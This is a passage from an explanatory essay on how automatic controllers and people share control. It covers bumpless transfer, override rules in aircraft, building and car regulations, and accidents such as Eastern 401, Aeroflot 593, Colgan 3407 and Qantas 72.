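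In the room, suppose the tracking time Tt is one minute. The operator's setting is 14 units, and integral action still lowers the integral by 2 units a minute. The computed output settles at 12 units, where the tracking term offsets that decrease. Åström and Murray note that tracking is exact only when the error is zero. A shorter tracking time brings the computed output closer to the operator's setting, and a Tt of 0.1 minutes would give 13.8 units. However, if tracking is too fast, measurement noise can reset the integral when it shouldn't.

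The controller can also freeze its integral during manual control, or set it at the moment of switching so that the two outputs match. The four methods have different effects when the operator returns the furnace to automatic:

| Integral during manual control | Computed output after ten minutes | What the furnace does on return |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running | −10 units | Drops from 14 units to 0 and stays off for two minutes |
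| Frozen | 10 units | Drops from 14 units to 10 |
| Tracks, with Tt of one minute | 12 units | Drops from 14 units to 12, then falls gradually to 10 |
| Set to match at the switch | 14 units | Starts at 14 units, then falls gradually to 10 |

Freezing works well here because the room still needs 10 units of heat at 20 °C. If the weather had turned colder in the meantime, the stored value would be out of date.

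### Bumpless transfer

Bumpless transfer means the output does not jump when control passes between a person and a controller. McMillan, in *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?*, an advice column from the International Society of Automation, calls it a basic requirement for all loops. He gives the formula b = mo − Kc·e, where b is the bias (the controller's output at zero error), mo is the operator's manual output, Kc is the proportional gain and e is the error. With a gain of 4, a manual output of 14 units and an error of −4, the room's bias would be 14 − 4 × (−4) = 30. The first automatic output would then be 4 × (−4) + 30 = 14 units, the same as the operator's setting.

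Industrial controllers do this automatically. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a controller that adjusts its bias in this way even without integral action, and then keeps the adjusted value. In the room, this would make a controller with a bias of 30 and no integral action go on supplying 14 units and hold the temperature at 24 °C indefinitely, although the dial still read 20 °C. The manual also describes a setting that turns the adjustment off.

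The same idea works for switching between two automatic controllers. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes a turbine with one controller that maximizes power and another that follows a power target. Both run in parallel, and before switching, the turbine gives the incoming controller a starting state that makes the change smooth.

Other controllers store no output. They calculate only how much to change the actuator's position, so the position itself serves as the integral, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues explain. If an operator moves the valve by hand, the controller continues from its new position. A trim motor works much like this, because each command moves the stabilizer from its present position.

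A smooth handover can still leave the person with a bad starting point. At Nagoya, the stabilizer did not jump when the autopilots disconnected, but the excess trim had built up in its physical position, so resetting a number in the computer could not remove it.

### Keeping the old set point or adopting a new one

Bumpless transfer determines where the output starts, but the designer must still choose the controller's set point. If the controller keeps the old set point of 20 °C, the furnace starts at 14 units and the room cools smoothly, to about 21.5 °C after two minutes and 20.3 °C after five. If the controller instead uses the room temperature at the moment of switching as its set point, the room stays at 24 °C until somebody turns the dial.

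People use "bumpless transfer" for both conventions, so two operators could use the term and expect different temperatures. Brian Hrankowsky, the engineer whose question McMillan answers, estimated that 99% of people at the plants he knew meant that the set point adopts the measured value, and 1% meant that the controller keeps its set point and brings the measured value back to it. He thought some packaged equipment behaved in the second way, because a recipe fixes its set point and starting or stopping the machine changes only the mode.

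Keeping the old set point treats the override as temporary, which suits an operator who warmed the room only to dry some paint. If the controller adopts the new value instead, it treats the override as an instruction, as the learning robots treated a push. This suits an operator who spent ten minutes finding a comfortable temperature. However, the controller adopts whatever temperature it measures when the operator switches back to automatic control, so if the room is still warming up and has reached only 22.6 °C, that becomes the set point.

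McMillan recommends letting the process and operators' needs determine whether the controller keeps its old set point or adopts the measured value, and says that adopting the measured value gets the process to its target sooner in some chemical plants. Bumpless transfer cancels the proportional response to any error present at the switch, so a controller that keeps its old set point removes that error only through slow integral action. If the controller adopts the measured value and a start-up program then changes the set point, proportional action responds to the change at once. However, the sudden change in output can disturb other equipment and worry operators.

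### When the controller starts acting again

A designer also has to decide what ends an override. Four rules are common, and each prevents one kind of error while making another more likely:

| The controller starts again | Example | Error it guards against | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on a deliberate act | Stabilizer trim cutout switches on the Boeing 737 | Automation returning while the person still needs control | A manual setting that everyone forgets |
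| After a fixed time | Heating controller that restores integral action after the plant has run for a set period | A function that nobody remembers to restore | A return that comes too early or too late |
| When a condition clears | Redesigned MCAS | Repeated activation when nothing has changed | A return caused by a false reading, or rapid switching near the threshold |
| As soon as the person lets go | Boeing 737-800 autothrottle in its landing mode | A brief push that leaves the machine without automatic control | Undoing an input that the person still needs |

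The manual/automatic switch on an industrial controller follows the first rule, and a forgotten manual setting can cause harm gradually. For example, if the operator leaves the furnace at 14 units and the outdoor temperature rises from 10 °C to 18 °C, the room reaches 32 °C. Deliberately switching back to automatic control can also surprise the next user, as when a Lion Air crew member restored the cutout switches the evening before Flight 610.

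With a timer, nobody has to remember, but the timer runs out whether or not the person has finished. The heating rule in the table, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe as a common protection against windup, uses only proportional action until the system has been on for a while. If the building is still cold after that period, the integral can start to wind up. The five-second reset in the original MCAS was also a timer.

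If the controller waits for a condition to clear before it resumes, its return depends on the state of the machine, but also on the sensor that measures the condition. When the measurement hovers around a threshold, the controller may also switch on and off repeatedly. Designers usually prevent this by using different thresholds for switching off and switching back on, as Boeing did in the redesigned MCAS.

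### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

The last rule is convenient for small adjustments, such as nudging the A300-600 onto the glide slope. But it relies on people letting go only when they no longer need control, and in an emergency somebody may let go for another reason.

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a false reading of −8 feet (Dutch Safety Board, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009*, 2010). The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, responded by switching to a mode meant for the last 27 feet of a landing and reducing the engines to idle. The crew wanted to slow down then, so nothing seemed wrong at first, but the speed kept falling until, at 460 feet, the stick shaker warned of a stall.

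The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the push was probably interrupted when the captain took over. The autothrottle was still on and immediately pulled the levers back. According to the Dutch Safety Board, nobody pushed them fully forward until nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled at a height of about 350 feet, too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

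Dekker's (2009) *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Dutch Safety Board, explains why the levers' return may have surprised the pilots. Pilots can push the levers forward by hand in the mode that normally follows a reduction to idle during descent, but in the landing mode the autothrottle pulls them back. The display showed "RETARD" for both modes, so the pilots could not tell from it which mode was active. The A300-600 at Nagoya had a similar fault, because the effect of a push on the column depended on the autopilot's mode.

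The two reports differ on the timing. Dekker puts full power less than five seconds after the warning and considers it unclear who first pushed the levers. The Dutch Safety Board's version is probably more reliable because it comes from the completed investigation. In both reports, the autothrottle took back control within seconds of a pilot's correct response.

The loss of speed came from the false altitude and the crew's failure to notice the speed falling, not from the autothrottle's return. But the return used up some of the little time the crew had. The Dutch Safety Board found that the aircraft would have kept flying normally if the crew had carried out the recovery procedure correctly as soon as the warning began. Dekker says only that the delay may have contributed to the failed recovery.

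When someone is watching the machine, a deliberate return is usually the safest of the four rules, particularly if the person gets a reminder that manual control is still on. People usually have time to notice a forgotten setting, whereas the pilots at Amsterdam had only seconds to discover that the autothrottle had undone their input. A timed return makes more sense for an office thermostat, because if automatic control resumes too early, the temperature is only a few degrees off and the occupant can turn the dial again.

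## Rules that decide whose command wins

Engineers set an override priority, the rule that decides which command prevails when a person and a controller disagree. On the Turkish Airlines flight, a pilot's push on the thrust levers prevailed only until the pilot let go. The autopilot at Nagoya gave up too little control, while other autopilots have given up part of their control when nobody meant to take it.

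### Four ways to build in priority

A sensor or a slipping clutch can disconnect a controller when a person pushes harder than a set threshold. The person doesn't have to find a switch or know which system is acting, but the designer has to choose a threshold that separates a deliberate push from an accidental one.

A separate cutoff switch avoids that choice, because people rarely press it without meaning to stop something. It helps only if the person knows which controller is causing the problem. The captain of Lion Air Flight 610 never used the stabilizer trim cutout switches, which would have stopped MCAS at once.

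Designers can also limit the controller's authority so that a person can always overpower it. Suppose an autopilot's motor can pull on the control column with at most 20 pounds of force. A pilot who pulls the other way with 30 pounds moves the column, whether or not the autopilot detects the pull. The limit has to cover every actuator the controller can use. At Nagoya, the first officer overpowered the autopilot on the elevator, but the autopilot still controlled the stabilizer.

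A ranked list gives each source of commands a fixed priority, and the machine follows the highest-ranked source that currently has a command. Building controls work this way. Aircraft designers mostly combine the other three methods.

### The aircraft rule and its history

US airworthiness standards group the autopilot and automatic thrust control with the flight director, a display of steering commands for the pilot to follow. Together they make up the flight guidance system. The rule that governs it is 14 CFR 25.1329, and two paragraphs in eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, the online edition of the federal text, deal with overrides:

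- **Paragraph (l):** The autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls.
- **Paragraph (m):** The crew must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while the automatic thrust control is operating, and it may not create a potential hazard when they do.

Other paragraphs require quick-disengagement controls for the autopilot on both control wheels and for automatic thrust on the thrust levers. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visual and audible warning.

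Paragraph (l) specifies the result and leaves the method to the manufacturer, who may keep the autopilot engaged when a pilot pushes against it, provided that is safe. After Nagoya, the NTSB had instead asked for a requirement that the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushes.

Before this rule, the FAA had concentrated on autopilot failures. It explained in an interim policy, *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, that it had traditionally approved autopilots as conveniences that reduced the crew's workload and left the crew responsible for the flight path. That approach could miss a case like Nagoya, where the autopilot worked as designed. In 1994 the FAA set up a team to study how crews interacted with automation, and the team identified hazardous out-of-trim conditions that pilots and autopilots created together.

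The FAA proposed the new rule in 2004, and it took effect on 11 May 2006. The Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) lists the earlier of the two MD-11 upsets, in July 1996, among the events behind the rule. The captain had told the first officer to slow a descent that the autopilot was flying. The aircraft then pitched abruptly, with a load of 2.3 times gravity, injuring four people. The NTSB asked for new autopilots that would prevent upsets when pilots moved the controls by hand.

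The same notice links Nagoya to a recommendation numbered A-92-035, which appears to be an error. That recommendation dates from two years before the crash and concerns autopilot failures that tilt an aircraft too slowly for the crew to feel. It fits a 1991 incident that the FAA describes, in which an airliner rolled into a steep bank and lost nearly 10,000 feet before the pilots recovered.

The French manufacturer Dassault objected to the part of the FAA's proposal that treated a pilot's override of an engaged autopilot as a normal event, stressing that pilots are responsible for knowing their systems and following the correct procedures. The classification matters because it determines how sharply the aircraft may lurch when the autopilot disengages. In normal conditions, the lurch must be well within the crew's ability to handle and may cause no more than some physical discomfort. In abnormal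 conditions, the rule allows a lurch that could cause non-fatal injuries.

The FAA kept its classification. It replied in the Federal Register that several accidents and incidents over the previous 15 years had begun with an override, and that pilots do not always disconnect the autopilot first, whatever their training. A pilot might push on the controls to avoid another aircraft, or to help an autopilot that seemed to be doing badly, and the result had to be safe in either case. The FAA had the better argument, because Airbus's manual had told crews not to work against the autopilot and the crew at Nagoya worked against it anyway. But the rule applies only to new designs and some changes to existing ones, so it did not remove the older behaviour from aircraft already flying.

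### What the autopilot and its trim should do

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (Advisory Circular 25.1329-1C, 2014) gives manufacturers one accepted way to comply with the rule. Chapter 3 defines an override as a crew action to prevent, oppose or alter what the system is doing without first disengaging it.

An autopilot designed to disengage on force should do so when a pilot pushes hard enough to suggest they mean to overpower it, but not when someone gently bumps the column while getting into a seat. The FAA gives 25 pounds as a force that has worked on some aircraft outside the approach phase. It accepts higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, where an unwanted disconnection would be more disruptive.

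A threshold leaves a range of forces that are too weak to disconnect the autopilot but strong enough to disturb it. Suppose the threshold is 25 pounds and a pilot pushes on the column with a steady 20. The autopilot stays engaged and has to counter the push. If it does so by running the trim, as at Nagoya, the aircraft lurches when the autopilot disconnects. The circular therefore advises against letting the automatic trim oppose the pilot so far that disengagement would cause unacceptable motion. Holding the trim still while the pilot is pushing is one way to follow this advice.

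Paragraph 99.f describes how test pilots should check all this in flight:

1. They push on each control for which the autopilot should disengage, and repeat the test with the force building up faster each time. They observe the aircraft both as the force comes on and after they release it.
2. They hold the pitch control with a force below the threshold and check what the automatic trim does.
3. If the autopilot has no automatic disengagement, they override it for an extended period, then press the quick-disengagement button and assess how the aircraft responds.

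The third test nearly repeats what happened at Nagoya. The circular also calls for testing with several autopilot channels engaged, as in some automatic landings, because their combined force can be harder to overcome.

Some of the advice is weaker than the NTSB wanted. It lets a manufacturer keep an autopilot that never disengages when the pilot applies force to the controls, and deal with the resulting lurch through an alert and a crew procedure. The Orly incident is a reason to be wary of this approach, because a warning there did not prevent the stall. Stopping the trim protects a crew that misses the alert.

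The FAA also lets manufacturers choose whether the autopilot disengages smoothly or the switch does nothing when a pilot uses the manual trim switch with the autopilot on. On the Nagoya aircraft, the switch did nothing. On an aircraft that met the newer rule, the switch might still do nothing, but the autopilot should not have built up a dangerous amount of trim.

A pilot should be able to override automatic thrust by moving the levers with one hand while flying with the other. The system may stay engaged during the override, but test pilots have to check for hazards both while they push the levers and after they release them. The check after release covers what happened near Amsterdam.

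### Why MCAS was not an autopilot in this sense

MCAS moved the stabilizer only when the autopilot was off, so pilots had no engaged autopilot to override during an MCAS activation. The FAA's definition of flight guidance includes the autopilot's interactions with stability and trim functions. But stability augmentation, which adjusts how an aircraft handles while a pilot flies it, has its own rule, 14 CFR 25.672.

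That rule also requires that, if a stability function fails, pilots can initially counter the failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the function off or by moving the flight controls in the normal way. Section 25.672 deals with failures, while paragraph (l) of the autopilot rule also covers a pilot who pushes against a working system. With MCAS, moving the controls in the normal way meant pulling the column back, which did not stop the trim.

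### A ranked list in a building

In many large buildings, fans, valves and dampers take commands from several computers at once. BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment, settles conflicts between these commands with a priority array. This is a list of 16 numbered slots attached to each output that accepts commands. Every command goes into a slot, and the output takes the value in the lowest-numbered slot that isn't empty. If all 16 are empty, it takes a preset default.

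The standard assigns some of the slots to particular uses:

| Slot | Use |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety, such as a firefighter's control panel |
| 2 | Automatic life safety, such as a fire alarm system |
| 5 | Control of critical equipment |
| 6 | Minimum on and off times, which protect motors from rapid switching |
| 8 | Manual commands from a building operator |
| 16 | The lowest priority, often used for schedules |

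Suppose an exhaust fan normally follows a schedule that runs it at 40% speed during the day. An operator turns it down because of the noise, and later a fire alarm runs it at full speed to clear smoke. The default is 0%, and a dash marks an empty slot:

| Time | Event | Slot 2: fire | Slot 8: operator | Slot 16: schedule | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Schedule starts the fan | – | – | 40% | 40% |
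| 10:00 | Operator turns it down | – | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 11:00 | Fire alarm starts smoke extraction | 100% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 11:30 | Fire system releases its command | – | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 12:00 | Operator releases the manual command | – | – | 40% | 40% |
| 18:00 | Schedule releases its command | – | – | – | 0% |

The fire command did not erase the operator's setting, so the fan returned to 20% without anyone having to remember it. A source releases its command by writing an empty value to its own slot. Writing 0% would not release the command, because 0% tells the fan to stop and would block every slot below it.

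The array selects one command and ignores the rest, whereas the stabilizer on the Lion Air flight added the pilots' trim to MCAS's. Conflicting commands from a person and a schedule therefore can't drive the fan further and further from both settings. But a deliberate-return rule makes it easy to forget a manual setting. If the operator goes home at noon without releasing the command, the fan stays at 20% indefinitely, even though the schedule keeps writing new values into slot 16.

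A command's rank in this list depends on its purpose and the harm that could follow if it were overridden, so people do not always outrank machines. A firefighter in slot 1 outranks the alarm system, which outranks the building operator, who outranks the schedule. An operator who switches off a large motor and tries to restart it a few seconds later may also have to wait, because slot 6 can keep the motor off until its minimum off time has passed.

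Each slot in the array holds only one value. If two programs both write to slot 8, the later value replaces the earlier one, and either program can release a command that the other still needs. An operator can also write a value to slot 8 during a fire alarm and see no change at the fan. Unless the screen shows which slot is in control, the operator may conclude that the fan is broken.

### Stopping a machine and steering a car

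The international standard ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop on factory machinery to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode. The stop command stays in force until somebody resets the button by hand. Resetting must not restart the machine; it only allows a separate start command to work again.

A conveyor might start whenever a sensor detects a box. If a worker whose sleeve is caught hits the emergency stop, the conveyor has to ignore the sensor, even if the box is still there. When a colleague resets the button, the conveyor stays still until someone deliberately starts it, so the worker doesn't have to get clear before the sensor can restart it. By contrast, the five-second reset in the original MCAS allowed it to resume without any new command from the pilots.

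Even this stop must not weaken other protections. If an electromagnet is holding up a steel plate, cutting all the power would drop the plate on anyone underneath, so the designer has to decide which parts should lose power and which should keep it. Aircraft have no equivalent button for the same reason. Unlike a conveyor, which is usually safe when stationary, an aircraft still needs somebody to fly it after the automation has stopped.

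A car's steering assistance has to yield to the driver while the car keeps moving. UN Regulation 79, which many countries apply to steering equipment, requires that drivers can override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. For systems that keep a car in its lane, overriding must not take more than 50 newtons (about 11 pounds) of force at the steering wheel. That is less than half the 25 pounds the FAA mentions for an autopilot. A low limit makes sense in a car because a driver may have to swerve around a cyclist with almost no warning.

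UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers systems that assist with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible for the car. It requires that the driver can override the system or switch it off at any time. An upper limit on the force needed to override the steering assistance ensures that it yields to deliberate steering. The manufacturer also needs a lower limit so that it doesn't yield to accidental contact, such as a knee against the wheel.

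### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

A threshold that was easy to cross contributed to the crash of a Lockheed L-1011 near Miami on 29 December 1972, which killed 101 of the 176 people on board. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Eastern Air Lines, Inc. L-1011, N310EA* (1973) describes how the crew broke off an approach because the green light confirming that the nose wheel was down had not come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet, the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot, and the crew began working on the light.

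The autopilot could hold an altitude, but a push or pull of 15 pounds on the column released that function. The controlled variable then changed from altitude to pitch, and the autopilot held whatever pitch angle the pilots' light forces on the column had set. An aircraft that holds its pitch will still descend if the thrust falls.

About 80 seconds after the captain's order, the flight recorder registered a small downward movement as the captain was telling the second officer to go below and look at the nose wheel. The NTSB thought the captain might have accidentally released the altitude hold by pushing the column while turning to speak. The aircraft lost 100 feet before a nose-up input stopped the descent.

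Over the last 160 seconds the pilots reduced thrust several times, probably on purpose, because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted. These reductions and slight nose-down movements of the controls started a descent that nobody noticed. A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, and none of the crew mentioned it. A controller saw a reading of 900 feet on the radar and asked how things were coming along, but such readings were sometimes wrong, and the crew's reply gave no hint of trouble. Seven seconds before impact the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

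The crew had little indication that the altitude hold had disengaged. The autopilot's engagement lever stayed where it was, and no disconnection warning appeared. A light on the panel and the letters "ALT" on each pilot's display went out. A sideways force on the wheel would at least have moved the lever. The crew were also poorly prepared for the mode they were in, because Eastern's procedures did not allow pilots to fly the L-1011 in that mode, and they did not know how little force it took to change the aircraft's pitch.

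The aircraft's two autopilot computers also had different thresholds, 15 pounds in one and 20 in the other. With the 15-pound computer in use, a push of between 15 and 20 pounds could have released the altitude hold while the first officer's display still showed it as on. The NTSB did not consider this critical, because the crew had probably engaged the 20-pound computer, and a push strong enough to release that one would have changed both displays correctly.

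The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes. The finding is fair, since the altimeters were working and nobody had clearly been given the job of flying. But the crew had engaged the autopilot so they could attend to something else, and it stopped holding the altitude without a signal strong enough to draw their attention back.

### Aeroflot Flight 593

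An Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong crashed in Siberia on the night of 22 March 1994, five weeks before the Nagoya accident, killing all 75 people on board. According to the Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994), the relief captain had let his two children take turns in the left-hand pilot's seat. He used the autopilot's heading knob to turn the aircraft so that each child would seem to be flying it.

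The captain's 15-year-old son turned the wheel, and he and the co-pilot were both holding their controls as the autopilot commanded a roll back to its course. When their combined force reached 11 to 13 kg (24 to 29 pounds), a clutch disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll. The manual gave the threshold as 15 to 17 kg. Because two people shared the force, the co-pilot may not have felt the release, or may have attributed it to the boy.

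The clutch released only the roll control, and no light or sound signaled the release. The displays kept showing the autopilot's earlier mode. With the control wheels held slightly to the right, the bank grew too slowly for anyone to feel, and the boy was the first to ask why the aircraft was turning. The pilots thought it was entering a holding pattern. About 20 seconds after the release, the bank passed 45°, the operating limit.

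Meanwhile the autopilot was still holding the altitude. A banked wing directs part of its lift sideways, so an aircraft needs more total lift to stay at the same altitude in a turn, by a factor of 1/cos(bank angle). At 50° the factor is about 1.6, which matches the load on the flight recorder when the aircraft began to shake. The autopilot had got the extra lift by raising the angle of attack, which brought the wing close to a stall. The aircraft then stalled and dived. The pilots nearly regained control, but it hit the ground about two and a half minutes after the clutch released.

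The partial release may have been more dangerous than a complete one. If the autopilot had also released pitch control, it could not have kept raising the nose to hold altitude in a steepening turn, and the full disconnection would have set off an alarm. That alarm sounded only when the autopilot disengaged completely, after the aircraft had begun to dive. The commission blamed the captain for letting his son handle the controls and the co-pilot for responding late and incorrectly. It also recommended finding a way to prevent the autopilot from releasing the ailerons without a warning.

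### Choosing a threshold and announcing who has control

The release forces in these accidents were not far apart. Eastern's autopilot stopped holding altitude at 15 or 20 pounds, Aeroflot's stopped controlling roll at 24 to 29, and the A300's at Nagoya disconnected at about 33 in most modes. The FAA's example of 25 pounds is in the middle. Forces on a column and on a wheel are not strictly comparable, but these figures suggest that no single force threshold separates all accidental pushes from deliberate ones.

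Lowering the force threshold helps a pilot who needs control quickly, but makes it more likely that an elbow or a turning body will release the autopilot. Raising it prevents some accidental releases, but lets a pilot push harder while the autopilot stays engaged and pushes back. A designer who raises the threshold therefore has more reason to stop the trim from running while the pilot pushes. Measuring how long a force lasts can help exclude brief bumps, but it would not have excluded the Aeroflot co-pilot, who held the wheel for many seconds without meaning to take over.

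Some pushes will always fall on the wrong side of the threshold, so the crew needs to know at once what a push has done. Announcing the release would probably have made both mistakes easy to correct. Eastern's crew had more than four minutes to switch the altitude hold back on, and the Aeroflot pilots had about 20 seconds before the bank passed its limit.

The current rule addresses several of these faults. The eCFR text requires an indication of the current mode and of any mode change. A switch's position does not count as that indication, so a lever like Eastern's would not be enough. The FAA adds that if an autopilot can engage separately in pitch and roll, the display should show the status of each. However, the loud warning is required only when the autopilot disengages. If a push released altitude hold but left the autopilot on, that would count as a mode change, which a manufacturer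 could announce more quietly.

Manufacturers told the FAA that some of the conditions it wanted crews alerted to occur in ordinary flight, and that useful alerts would be hard to provide without frequent false alarms. The FAA agreed that a badly designed alert could prompt unnecessary action, but it still wanted earlier warnings for some cases. For example, if an autopilot is holding an aircraft far out of trim, the crew should be warned before it disconnects. This approach, which engineers call "bark before bite", gives the pilots time to take hold of the controls and prepare for the force they are about to feel.

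## When the automation should have the last word

An emergency stop overrides every other function of a factory machine, and a car's steering assistance has to yield to the driver. Both rules are based on the assumption that a person who deliberately takes control is probably right. But pilots have sometimes taken control and been wrong, and some aircraft now have limits that no movement of the controls can exceed.

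### The case for the person

Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* quotes Boeing's design philosophy: "The pilot is the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane". Such a rule has three main reasons. A pilot may know something that the sensors do not measure, or realise that a sensor has failed. The pilot is also responsible for the flight. And if the designers made a mistake, the pilot is the last person who can make up for it.

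Responsibility is the weakest of these reasons, because passengers care more about whether the aircraft crashes than about who is blamed. It would be unfair to blame a pilot for a crash they had no power to prevent, but a manufacturer that takes some control away from pilots can accept responsibility for the result. The other two reasons depend on whether the pilot or the automation is more likely to be right, which varies from case to case.

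### Hard and soft limits

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore limit what the pilot's input does. A hard limit prevents any control input from taking the aircraft past a set value, while a soft limit lets the pilot go past it by using extra force.

In the usual operating mode, called normal law, Airbus flight computers set hard limits on bank, pitch, speed, angle of attack and load factor. Near a stall, a pilot who pulls the sidestick all the way back gets the highest angle of attack that the computers allow. The pilot still chooses the set point, but only within a fixed range.

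Boeing introduced soft limits on the 777. According to the aviation magazine Airways, the pilot feels resistance in the controls and gets visual alerts and warning sounds as the aircraft nears a limit, but can still exceed it in an emergency. For example, if the pilot rolls past a preset bank angle, the wheel pushes back, and the pilot can overcome it by turning harder.

Aviation Today (1999) reports Airbus's argument that hard limits let pilots use the aircraft's full performance more consistently, with less risk of overstressing it. A pilot who suddenly sees a hill ahead can pull fully back without judging how hard is too hard. But the limits leave some of the aircraft's strength unused. Airbus limits the load to 2.5 g, or 2.5 times the normal force of gravity, though the structure has a 50% safety margin and could probably withstand about 3.75 g. At the same speed, a pull-up at 3.75 g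 would need only about 55% of the height needed at 2.5 g.

That extra performance is available only at higher speeds. The load a wing can produce before it stalls grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft has to fly at almost 1.6 times its stall speed to reach even 2.5 g. On approach, at perhaps 1.3 times its stall speed, it would stall at about 1.7 g, so the limit on angle of attack matters much more there than the limit on load.

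Airbus (2023) reports that accidents involving loss of control in flight have fallen by 89% on the latest generation of airliners with these protections. The figure is weak evidence for hard limits in particular, because Airbus lists the Boeing 777 and 787 among the protected aircraft, and newer airliners differ from older ones in many other ways.

### Colgan Air Flight 3407

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Bombardier Q400 was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its speed fell too low and neither pilot reacted. NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) reports that the stick shaker started at 131 knots and the autopilot disconnected. A switch that the crew used in icing conditions had made this stall warning come early, so the aircraft was not yet close to stalling. The captain could have recovered by lowering the nose and adding full power, but he pulled back on the control column and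 the wing stalled.

The Q400 also has a stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward to lower the nose. On some other aircraft the pusher acts before a stall, but on the Q400 it acts once the wing has stalled. It is a soft limit, because a pilot can overpower it with an initial pull of 80 pounds and then a steady 66, or switch it off with a button. A Bombardier engineer testified that the force was meant to get a pilot's attention while still letting them override a pusher that had activated by mistake.

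| Seconds after the stick shaker started | Event | Captain's pull that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Autopilot disconnects | 37 pounds |
| 7 | Stick pusher activates | 41 pounds |
| 13 | Stick pusher activates again | 90 pounds |
| 23 | Stick pusher activates a third time | 160 pounds |
| 27 | Recording ends | |

After the stick pusher first activated, the captain pulled with less force than was needed to overpower it. But the pusher also releases outside certain limits of bank, pitch and load, and the aircraft was rolling to 105°, so it may have released on its own. After the second and third activations, the captain pulled hard enough to overpower it. The aircraft hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

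The captain had no information that the sensors lacked. The speed display had shown the approaching danger for 18 seconds, and the shaker and pusher both responded to a real problem. The NTSB concluded that his inputs were consistent with startle and confusion, and that he did not recognise the pusher's movement as part of a recovery. Another Colgan crew later got a stick shaker warning on approach to Burlington, Vermont, after losing track of the same icing switch. That captain pushed forward and added full power, and the warning stopped. So a soft limit can work with one pilot and fail with another from the same airline.

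A stick pusher that the pilots couldn't overpower might not have saved Flight 3407. The NTSB said only that the aircraft might have recovered in time if the captain had let the pusher lower the nose and then responded properly. The first officer had also retracted the flaps, which raised the stall speed.

A hard limit on angle of attack would have acted earlier, when the captain first pulled back. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a French investigation, covers an Air France A321 that lost speed on approach to Paris in July 2012 without the crew noticing. The angle-of-attack protection activated, and the incident caused no damage. The crew might have recovered without it, but with the protection, recovery did not depend on their first control movement being correct.

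### Qantas Flight 72

Hard limits are dangerous when the computers act on a false measurement. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when the autopilot disconnected and false stall warnings began. The captain took over, and two minutes later the nose dropped. AIN (2017), an aviation news outlet, reports that he pulled the sidestick almost to its stop and the aircraft did not respond.

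The Australian investigators' interim report, ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2009), traces the fault to one of three units that process sensor data. It was sending brief false values, or spikes. The real angle of attack was about 2°, but some spikes put it at 50.6°. For most measurements, the flight control computers used the middle of the three values, so one bad value had little effect. They treated angle of attack differently, because air flowing slightly sideways affects the vanes on each side of the nose differently:

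1. The computers averaged the readings from one vane on each side.
2. If either reading differed too much from the middle value of all three, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. They then returned to the current average.

If a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers included it in the average. Averaging readings of 2.1° and 50.6° gives about 26°, although a filter limited how quickly the computers' value could change. The computers would have rejected the faulty unit if an error had lasted continuously for more than a second, but the spikes were too short. The flight recorder captured 42 spikes, and only two caused the aircraft to pitch down.

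In the first upset, the computers commanded 10° of nose-down elevator. The hard limit on angle of attack supplied only 4°, and a separate function that offsets a tendency for the nose to rise at high speed supplied the other 6°. The captain pulled back about a second after the upset began, but the aircraft lost 650 feet before it responded.

According to the ATSB's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds. The sudden pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling, and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A soft limit would probably not have prevented most of these injuries, because the captain could hardly have reacted sooner.

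A second, milder upset followed less than three minutes later, and the aircraft again did not respond at first when the captain pulled back. By then the computers had registered several faults, which switched the aircraft from normal law to alternate law, a mode without this angle-of-attack protection. This change, which the crew had not selected, removed one of the two sources of the false command. The other became inactive about 18 minutes later, when the aircraft had slowed down. The captain flew by hand to Learmonth and landed safely.

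Airbus later redesigned how the computers process these readings. The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours of the flaw making an A330 or A340 pitch down, and considered a worse outcome very unlikely. The accident is therefore stronger evidence against trusting a single data source than against hard limits in general.

### The Lufthansa A321

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board was climbing after take-off from Bilbao, Spain. BFU (2015), Germany's accident investigation bureau, found that two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack vanes had frozen in place and kept giving a reading of about 4.5° for roughly an hour and a half.

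Airbus's protection takes effect at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 accelerated, this threshold fell to 4.2°, below the frozen reading. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display and disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose slightly, which allowed the protection to act. MCAS also required the autopilot to be off, among other conditions.

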